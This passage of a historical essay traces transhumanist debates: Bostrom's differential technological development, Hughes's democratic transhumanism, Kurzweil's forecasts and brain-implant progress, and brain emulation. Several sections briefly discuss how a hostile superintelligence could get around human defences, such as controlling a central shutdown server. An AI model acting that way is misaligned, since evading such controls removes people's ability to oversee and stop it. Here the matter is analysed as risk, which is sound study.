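Bostrom's rule of thumb for action was "Maxipok", or maximising the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. He preferred it to choosing the action with the best worst case because extinction is always possible, so following that rule would mean everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He also accepted force as a last resort. If a country refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, other countries would have to try to persuade it, then threaten it and finally attack. Yudkowsky's rule from only two years earlier, against suppressing other people's technologies, prohibited even lobbying for restrictions.

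### Changing the order of two technologies

Bostrom doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy ozone still does some good, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. His strategy of "differential technological development" was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before new biological weapons.

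He applied the strategy to nanotechnology and superintelligence. He expected destructive nanomachines to be easier to build than defences against them, which would leave a period of vulnerability. A superintelligence could shorten that period by designing the defences quickly, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He concluded that superintelligence should come first.

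To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the period of vulnerability carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction each year and lasts ten years, or only one year if a superintelligence already exists. Suppose also that creating a superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction whenever it happens.

| Order | Chance of surviving nanotechnology | Chance of surviving superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
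|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Superintelligence first | 98% | 80% | 78% |

Developing superintelligence before nanotechnology adds 13 percentage points, even though superintelligence itself is no safer. But this assumes that its builders did not take more risks to finish first. If hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above about 33 per cent, the advantage disappears. Slowing nanotechnology would produce the same order without that danger and leave more time to work on the superintelligence's goals.

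Bostrom wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". Like Yudkowsky's race argument, this supports hurrying only if extra time would not make the machine safer. As a possible exception, Bostrom allowed that nanotechnology might have to come first if uploading human brains is the safest route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

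Bostrom's strategy also requires people to know which technologies are protective. He wanted to promote surveillance and intelligence enhancement, but admitted that dictators could use surveillance and evil people could use enhanced intelligence. Where a technology was equally useful for attack and defence, he favoured it only in countries "we identify as responsible", though rival governments would each consider themselves responsible.

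### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

Bostrom wrote little in his paper about who would pay for new technologies or own them, but Hughes made these his main subjects. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which governments make sure enhancement technologies are safe and available to everyone, while individuals keep control over their own bodies. He regarded attitudes to such technologies as a new dimension of politics, separate from economic and cultural views. An Extropian and a social democrat could therefore both want longer lives but disagree about taxes, while a religious conservative and a left-wing environmentalist could unite to oppose genetic engineering.

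Hughes objected to the libertarians on practical as well as moral grounds. He wrote that people who cared only about their own liberty could not win a mass following because they had no answer to public worries about safety and fairness. When Natasha Vita-More announced a political action group in 2001 to defend new technology, he predicted that real campaigns would force the Extropians to admit how much science depends on the state. He also complained that the association's own FAQ, in its answer on inequality, first relied on the benefits of innovation trickling down to the poor, but he welcomed the passage on redistribution that followed.

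Many Extropians saw the state and any attempt to make people equal as threats to their plans for themselves. In a poll of their mailing list in February and March 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists of some kind. Max More had by then dropped the label "libertarian" for his philosophy, but Hughes pointed out that the recommended reading on economics still leaned heavily towards free markets. In 2004 the disagreement became an open struggle between the WTA's libertarian and left-liberal members. The association came out of it leaning centre-left, with Hughes as executive director.

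The WTA also had to limit the range of political views it accepted. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites was publishing neo-Nazi propaganda and calling for state-run eugenics. Some participants defended the site's right to be there, and the ring's owner closed the whole ring instead of expelling the site. In February 2002 the WTA resolved that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism and that organisations advocating them could not affiliate with it.

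Hughes also applied democratic transhumanism to machines, basing rights on personhood instead of being human. In *Natasha Interviews Dr. James Hughes, PhD* (2006), he said most transhumanists imagined that machine minds would surpass human understanding, become "co-equal citizens", or both. *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote* (2005), an article in the religious magazine First Things, attacked this basis for rights. It reported that *Citizen Cyborg* would treat some humans with severe cognitive impairments as "sentient property", while machines might one day vote.

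This summary is hostile, but the problem is real. If rights depend entirely on mental capacity, some humans will have fewer rights than a capable machine. A defender of machine rights could avoid this by treating the relevant capacities as sufficient for rights but not necessary. Machines could then qualify and no human would be excluded, but the defender would have to give up the claim that species is irrelevant.

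In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for the "ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". Hughes could work on policy there without first settling the association's internal disputes.

### The singularity as "techno-Rapture"

Hughes was also one of the first transhumanists to criticise his own movement's expectations of AI as religious. In 2002 he called the singularity "a vision of techno-Rapture" for people who liked technology and felt powerless. He argued that, like the Second Coming, it requires no collective action, because the machine arrives and solves everything. He said each believer tries to keep up with technology and be among the saved. He quoted Moravec's remark that it doesn't matter what people do, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

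Hughes conceded that believers in the singularity argued from measurable trends, unlike other millenarian movements. This matters because explaining why a prediction appeals to people does not show that it is false. His description also fits some believers better than others. Yudkowsky's singularitarians had to act and to share everyone else's fate, but he expected that a single machine would leave little for politics to do. Hughes's warning applies to that expectation, since people who share it have no reason to prepare laws for a slower or less complete change.

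In a later article in the journal *Zygon*, Hughes treated "Singularitarian millennialism" as a separate branch of transhumanism. He also considered how the millennial beliefs of transhumanists, or of the apocalyptic Christians who feared them, might inspire violence.

### What the members believed

The association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005. Metanexus reports that more than 1,100 responded, 45 per cent of them in the United States. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, cites a 2005 report by Hughes, according to which 70 per cent of members supported human rights for robots "who think and feel like human beings", as long as the robots "aren't a threat" to people.

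Harris calls the survey representative, but it may not reflect the opinions of the whole membership. Respondents did resemble the membership in where they lived, but most of the association's roughly 3,000 members did not answer, and those who did may have cared more about such questions. The wording also let respondents avoid the hardest problems, which are how anyone could know that a robot feels and whether a dangerous one should have rights. Somebody could support rights for the harmless robot in the question and still want to switch off a superintelligence.

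The third survey appeared in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90 per cent of respondents were male and that almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds concluded that a large minority was happily promoting technologies it expected to have terrible results. But "cataclysmic" can also describe any sudden, violent upheaval, and a member who looked forward to the singularity might have agreed with the statement in that sense.

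In 2013, in IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes discussed a later survey in which 52 per cent of supporters of singularitarianism expected such a change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of non-supporters. He admitted he was not sure what the supporters meant by the singularity. None of these surveys can show what AI researchers or the general public thought, or whether members acted on their answers. Harris found that the transhumanists' writings had little direct influence on academic work about AI rights for several years, even though the Declaration had raised the subject in 1998.

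### From the association to Oxford

The study of existential risk had more academic success. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where scholars could work on threats to humanity without joining a transhumanist organisation. The institute published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy*, Bostrom (2013) revised his classification of existential risks and argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save an expected 80,000 lives, and theories that also count future generations give a far larger figure. The calculation depends on the estimated reduction, and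 a policy's effect on such a small probability is very hard to measure. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

The association had become Humanity+ by the time its board adopted the revised Declaration in 2009. It still exists as an educational non-profit, and its executive director is Natasha Vita-More, who announced the closure of the Extropy Institute in 2006.

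## Kurzweil and his followers: merging with machines

Hughes had complained that each believer in the singularity tries to keep up with technology and be among the saved. Ray Kurzweil's plan for keeping up was that people would stay alive until they could connect their brains to computers, and would then be part of the intelligence that surpasses unaided humans. Vinge had considered something similar in 1993, though he was less sure it was safe.

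### Vinge's case for amplifying intelligence

Vinge called the approach "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems and engineers would only need to build on them. He also thought it had already begun, since people become slightly more capable whenever they get better at finding and sharing information. He did not want to take money from AI research, but he proposed some projects to run beside it:

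- chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer;
- decision software that takes guidance from its users as well as advising them;
- local networks that make a team more effective than its members;
- direct links between computers and the brain.

Vinge expected the first brain links to be slow. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and surgeons might not have to target exact neurons, because patients could learn to use whichever ones the device reached. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has looked much harder. He suggested trying it in animal embryos, while the brain was forming.

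Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he doubted it for two reasons. One of his reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. An enhanced person would start with human motives, which is reassuring only if those motives stay safe as the person becomes far more powerful.

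### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil was more confident because he believed he had found a law of progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. Any single method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another method and growth resumes. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the overall pattern as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

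Kurzweil's best example was computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 census to the personal computer. These machines used five successive technologies, the latest being the integrated circuit. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

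He also offered a mathematical model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available:

d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *V*, so *W* and *V* both grow exponentially.

He then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well. The solution is a double exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. (The formula he printed has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly than that, but his equations do give the result he wanted.)

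The model assumes that knowledge turns into computing power at a constant rate. If *V* grows only as the square root of *W*, because each improvement needs more knowledge than the last, the first version of the model produces linear growth. Hanson had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in 1998.

### Forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Large errors in this figure hardly worried him. If the brain were a thousand times more complex, he wrote, machines would match it about nine years later, and a factor of a billion would delay them by only about 24 years. Both figures assume that the growth in computing power continues.

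| Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010 | The fastest machines got there in about 2012 or 2013 |
| Glasses and contact lenses provide full visual immersion by 2010, writing images on the retina | This did not happen |
| $1,000 buys the calculating power of one brain around 2023 | Consumer graphics cards fell short by a factor of tens to hundreds, depending on the type of arithmetic |
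| Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, can scan a brain from inside by about 2030 | Nobody has built one |
| $1,000 buys the calculating power of all human brains around 2049 | Still open |

Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029, when he expected a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by conversing like a human, and 2045, for the singularity. He calculated the second date in 2005 from projections of computing prices and spending. By the mid-2040s, he estimated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he took to be the capacity of all human brains together. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year it would add a billion times that capacity. His date therefore marks when hardware reaches a certain scale, whereas Good and Vinge meant the creation of a greater intelligence, which could come before or after that.

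Kurzweil kept both dates, the first of which is still three years away, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He now predicted that by 2045 people would have expanded their intelligence a millionfold, mostly by linking their brains to remote computers, and he expected nanobots to begin making those links in the 2030s.

### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil applied his law to the whole history of life as well as to computers. He listed milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of printing, and plotted the time from each one to the next against how long ago it happened. The points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, which suggested that milestones had been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

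The main objection is that the curve comes from how the milestones are chosen. People know more about recent events and tend to think them more important. For example, somebody might list one event from 10,000 years ago and others from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so they shrink tenfold each time and form a perfect line, but only because the person chose one event for each factor of ten. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

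Kurzweil replied in 2005 with fifteen lists, taken from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which all showed a similar acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but not the objection about recent events, because the compilers lived at about the same time and shared the same view of the past. The computer data don't have this weakness, since speed and price are measurable, but they are evidence only about computing.

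Fisher and Severini found an early precedent in the historian Henry Adams, who worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal production doubled, and later extended it to human thought. Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil used calculations per second as a measure of thought, much as Adams had used fuel, but he conceded that enough hardware would not automatically produce human abilities. He expected to get the software by studying the brain.

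Some critics call Kurzweil's argument religious because he wrote of destiny and said that the purpose of life was to evolve. Kurzweil answered that these remarks described where technology would end up and were not the basis for his predictions. He said the trend was driven by commercial incentives, and that his own company sold more speech recognition software when it released a slightly better version.

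### Staying alive until the merger

Kurzweil defined the singularity partly by what people would do in it, which was to combine their brain power with computer power. They had to live long enough first. In 2004 he and a doctor, Terry Grossman, described three "bridges":

1. Diet, exercise, medical tests and supplements keep a person healthy with existing knowledge.
2. Biotechnology then slows or reverses ageing.
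3. Nanotechnology finally repairs the body from inside and connects the brain to machines.

Each bridge only needs to last until the next is ready. Kurzweil was taking about 250 supplements a day in 2005, and he has arranged for cryonics in case he dies too early. The plan succeeds if medicine reaches what its supporters call "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. If research adds three months a year, a person with ten years to live dies after about thirteen. If it adds twelve months, that person always has ten years left. Kurzweil expected this in the early 2030s, at least for people who look after themselves. This gain would be an average, so individuals would still die. He is 78 and would turn 97 in 2045.

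For the third bridge, Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots in the brain's blood vessels, communicating with neurons and one another by radio. They could add connections, suppress existing ones and expand a person's memory a trillionfold. They would not require surgery and would leave on command. He admitted that governments, extremists or a clever individual might slip nanobots into food or water to influence people's thoughts, or hack the ones already inside them.

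Kurzweil's plan for people who declined all this was vague. He expected superhuman minds to act as their "transcendent servants", using only a trivial part of their capacity. But being able to serve people easily does not give those minds a reason to do it, and his law of accelerating returns does not address what goals machines would have.

### The argument with Bill Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read an early version of one of Kurzweil's books in 1998 and was alarmed. In April 2000 he argued in *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves and small groups could make them. He proposed relinquishment, which included limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge.

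The two men often appeared together as pessimist and optimist, but Kurzweil usually found himself defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel dismissed self-copying nanotechnology as a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, and that acceleration would fit the same work into 25. He and Joy disagreed about how much to give up:

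- Giving up all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor feasible.
- Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would fail, because it was simply the end of a trend towards smaller devices in thousands of projects. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a ban would leave the technology to the least responsible people.
- Giving up narrowly defined products was sensible. Kurzweil called this "fine-grained" relinquishment.

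His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which such machines get all their instructions from a secure central server. Shutting off the server would stop the copying. He wanted regulators, computerised surveillance and defensive technology as well.

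Kurzweil took some comfort from how well society had contained computer viruses. The viruses copy themselves and do damage, but defences have kept the damage far below the value of computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill people, and argued that society would respond much more seriously to something that did. But programmers improved their defences against viruses by trial and error, which, as Bostrom argued a year later, cannot work against existential risks.

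These proposals suit nanobots better than a superintelligence, which could find a way to control the server. In 2005 Kurzweil conceded that no protection against a hostile superintelligence could be absolute. He thought purely technical defences would fail because a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's measures. He hoped that AI would grow out of human society and share its values. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), Kurzweil thought an open free market gave the best chance of aligning AI with human interests.

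Pueyo, an ecologist, tested that idea with a thought experiment in which markets have almost no legal limits and AI does exactly what they reward. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. What they keep is

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

Competition therefore pushes down everything after the first term. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines replace them. Payments to owners also disappear, because a firm that pays its shareholders grows more slowly than one that doesn't, so even the rich lose. All of this happens without any programmer making a mistake. The scenario is extreme, since real governments tax and regulate firms, but taxes and regulations limit the free market, which Kurzweil was relying on.

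### Singularity University

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize for private spaceflight, set up Singularity University in 2008 to teach people about accelerating technology. It opened on a NASA site in California in 2009, with Google among its first backers. It was never an accredited university. Forty students attended the first summer programme, which lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. They heard lectures on subjects such as AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, then formed teams to design projects that could help a billion people within ten years. Executives could take shorter courses.

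Singularity University became a for-profit company in 2013. From 2015 Google gave about $1.5 million a year to make the summer programme free for students, but it had stopped by early 2018. The company raised $32 million from investors in 2018, later left the NASA site, and now mainly sells courses and events to businesses. Its teaching could help a manager anticipate cheaper solar panels or DNA tests, but it had little bearing on whether people would keep any influence over a superintelligence.

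### From Altman's essay to brain implants

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media determined how they felt. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain, or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

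He considered merging with machines "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should form one team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he thought, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fade away.

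Hudson (2017), in *We're not in The Merge*, pointed out that the argument assumes the machines will want to bring people along. This is a serious gap, because an AI would have no reason to merge with humans unless it already cared about them, in which case merging wouldn't be needed to avoid a conflict. Altman's examples of a merger in progress are also discouraging, since in all of them the software influences the person. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that he restated the idea in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly".

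Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build implants that connect brains to computers. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralysed from the neck down, received one on 28 January 2024. Vance's magazine story *The Merge*, which has the same title as Altman's post, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. Arbaugh could then move a cursor by thinking.

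Some of the threads soon slipped out of the first patient's brain. His control of the cursor became slower and less accurate until engineers changed the software, after which he did better than before, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes still worked, compared with 39 per cent of the second patient's, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* reports that after a year Neuralink had three patients, who used their implants for an average of 6.5 hours a day.

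By January 2026, 21 people had Neuralink implants, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats the company's claim that several had matched the speed of an ordinary mouse user. One of them, Nick, used his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) adds that some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that no health authority has approved the device for general use. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the implant. Most of these figures come from the company, which naturally highlights its best patients.

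| Connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Three patients in a Stanford study, 2017 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 |
| Neuralink's first patient | About 4 to 10 |
| Nick, in his first week | Over 10 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Vinge's slow link for stroke victims, 1993 | 100 |
| Vinge's link through the optic nerve, 1993 | About 1,000,000 |

An implant that matches a computer mouse is a large gain for a paralysed person but no gain for somebody with working hands. The best result rose from 3.7 to about 10 bits per second in nearly nine years, doubling about every six years. At that pace, implants would reach Vinge's 100 bits per second in the mid-2040s. Two results are too few for a reliable trend, but they show no sign of the yearly doubling that Kurzweil found in computers. Musk is more hopeful and has promised to beat existing records by orders of magnitude within years.

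More electrodes haven't brought a proportional improvement either. Paradromics, a rival company, points out that Neuralink's first patient, whose implant has 1,024 electrodes, was about as fast as people using academic devices with up to 256. Moving a cursor may be a poor way to use a faster link. Implants that decode attempted speech do better. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes patients communicating at home at close to the speed of conversation, which is still no faster than people ordinarily talk.

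Altman has since co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. In January 2026 OpenAI, which he runs, invested in its first funding round, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts at about $250 million. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, writes that the start-up wants to use ultrasound to reach neurons without invasive surgery. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises much higher data rates and gives the long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", but contains no results from patients.

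### Whether a faster connection helps

A faster connection would help people tell machines what they want. A person sending ten bits per second for sixteen hours would send about 72 kilobytes, the length of a short book chapter or two, while at a million bits per second they would send about 7 gigabytes. With the faster connection, they might give an AI far more detailed instructions or check more of its work. But people with healthy hands manage only 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, so part of the limit may be how quickly they can decide what to do.

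Thinking time is a bigger problem. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, it would finish a task that takes a person 100 hours in less than half a second. If the biological brain kept a tenth of that work, its share would take ten hours, even with an instant connection to the machine. The pair could compete with a machine working alone only if the brain did almost none of the work.

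In the late 1990s Garry Kasparov promoted chess games between teams that each paired a human with a computer, as Vinge had suggested. For some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Kurzweil wrote that thinking outside biological brains would dominate well before the end of the century, since the total for all human brains was fixed at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By his figures for 2045, biological thought would contribute about a billionth of each year's new total. A person's wishes could still direct the machine part, but only if it is built to follow them. In that case, a slow link between brain and machine might be enough. If the machine part has other goals, a fast link makes it easier for it to change the person's mind. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals,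 and the more the software has to guess what a person wants, the more the outcome depends on the software.

Those who favour merging can reply that the alternatives are worse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that stopping AI would require unprecedented surveillance, and that people will need some fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. That may be so, but somebody would still have to make the machine part trustworthy, which is the problem the Singularity Institute was trying to solve for AI in general.

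Kurzweil replied that the machine part would count as human because it descends from human civilisation. By that standard, any AI that people build would be human, even one that killed everyone. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* takes the opposite view, calling Altman's version of the merger the extinction of the species. The two sides disagree partly about what "human" means, but anyone deciding whether to merge would also want to know whether they would survive it.

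Kurzweil imagined doctors replacing his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones. After each operation he feels like the same man, and his friends agree. Yet the result is the same as if the doctors had made an artificial copy of him and then destroyed the original, and he was sure that a copy would not be him, since he could be standing next to it. He noted that the body replaces its own particles all the time, and left open whether he would still be the same person after the gradual replacement.

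## Brain emulation: copying human minds before building AI

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would copy the entire brain at once and run the copy as software, whereas Kurzweil's imaginary doctors would turn a brain into a machine a few neurons at a time. Most transhumanists hoped emulation would let them survive death. Some also saw developing it before AI as a strategy, because the first minds to overtake ordinary humans would then have started out human. Bostrom called this kind of strategy differential technological development.

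### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a research plan after a two-day workshop in Oxford, which Hanson and Merkle attended. It distinguished an emulation, which copies the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which copies only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it did not.

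Making an emulation takes five steps:

1. *Preserve.* Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that its fine structure survives.
2. *Scan.* They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
3. *Trace the wiring.* Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the connections to other neurons. People then correct the mistakes.
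4. *Infer how each cell behaves.* A wiring map doesn't show, for example, how much input a neuron needs before it fires. Researchers have to estimate this from the cell's shape and molecules and from recordings of living brains.
5. *Simulate.* A computer updates every cell and synapse many times a second and exchanges signals with a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

People could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole brain produces thought, but they would need to know the rules that each small part follows. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the process to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, but must know the language it is written in.

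### How much detail is enough

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much processing it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at eight of these levels. They also calculated when $1 million would buy that much processing, first from the trend in supercomputer prices and then from the slower trend in ordinary computer prices.

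| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small chemicals | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 or 2087 |
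| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 or 2201 |

The level 5 figure comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each needing 1,000 calculations, 10,000 times a second. (The same multiplication at level 4 gives 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure, but by the roadmap's reckoning a tenfold error moves a date by only about five years.)

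The estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁸ because nobody knew which details of the brain matter. An ordinary computer can be emulated without simulating its electrons, because what a program does depends only on the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom called this "scale separation". Turbulent water lacks it, so ignoring the small eddies leads to wrong predictions about the large ones. If brains lack it too, emulating them may be impossible.

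In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped for something simpler, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Level 6 requires ten million times as much processing as level 4. The amount needed depends on how many chemical states each compartment has, how often the computer must update them, and whether microscope images reveal enough about what a synapse does. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

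The slower of their two price trends has held up better. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion of the relevant calculations per second, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. Fifteen H100s reach level 3, which roughly fits the slower trend's date of 2023. Level 4 would take about 15,000. The faster trend's date for level 4 was 2019, but nobody could buy that much computing power for $1 million then, and nobody can now.

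### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson published his essay in the magazine *Extropy*. He had worked in AI research for nine years and suspected that designing a mind was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. If so, computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence, and copying a brain would be easier. He later supported this with an informal survey, which he described to an audience in *The Age of Em*. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. They usually answered 5 to 10 per cent. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

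Hanson thought the most important fact about uploads was that they could be copied. A child needs about twenty years of care and education, while a copy of a trained adult can start work at once. His example was a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose that lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that a copy needs $20,000 a year to run its hardware and repay the loan that bought it, and that this lawyer thinks another $5,000 makes life worthwhile. She can keep making copies until the wage falls to $25,000. Other lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, and her copies come to make up much of the profession.

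The number of uploads could then grow as fast as investors would lend money and factories could make brains and bodies for them. Wages would fall for both uploads and ordinary people, but total wealth would rise quickly because there would be many more workers. Some uploads could also think faster. Hanson calculated that an upload running 260 times faster than a human might live in a body 7 millimetres tall, which would give off so much heat that it glowed "like Tinkerbell". If fast uploads could create wealth faster, interest rates would rise with their speed.

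He argued that most people could still gain. Take somebody with $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments. If wages fall by nine tenths and investment income grows tenfold, that person's income rises from $60,000 to $105,000. Somebody with the same wages and no investments is left with $5,000. Hanson therefore gave his readers some practical advice:

- Own a mixture of shares, property and other assets, and sell part of your future wages in exchange for such assets if you can.
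- If you can't diversify, save more.
- If you want to be one of the few people with many copies, ask yourself whether you would value a hard and alien life and could get along with people exactly like you, and try to be among the first.
- If you have signed up for cryonics, consider giving explicit permission for your brain to be uploaded.

The advice about selling future wages works only while buyers don't expect wages to collapse. People with nothing to invest would depend on politics. Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, and wanted the proceeds to go to those who lost out. He also opposed delay, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then be faster and cheaper to copy, and copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. To keep the peace, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people under the same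 institutions.

All of this requires copies to be cheap, and their cost depends on how detailed the emulation must be. Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. That much memory would fill about 1,600 H100 chips, so at the memo's price of $2 an hour per chip, a copy would cost about $3,100 an hour. The memo's more detailed model of the brain would need roughly 20,000 chips, at $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs $200 an hour. Hardware would have to become about 16 times cheaper on Hanson's figures, or 200 times cheaper on the memo's, before an emulation running at human speed could cost less than that professional.

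### Whether a copied mind would be safer

The argument for emulation as a safety measure is that copying a human mind also copies its values. The Singularity Institute had to work out how to describe benevolence to a machine, whereas an emulation of a kind person would already be kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that people would understand the abilities of emulations better than those of a newly designed AI. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some supporters of the field still hope for AI modelled on humans, which might be easier to align with human values.

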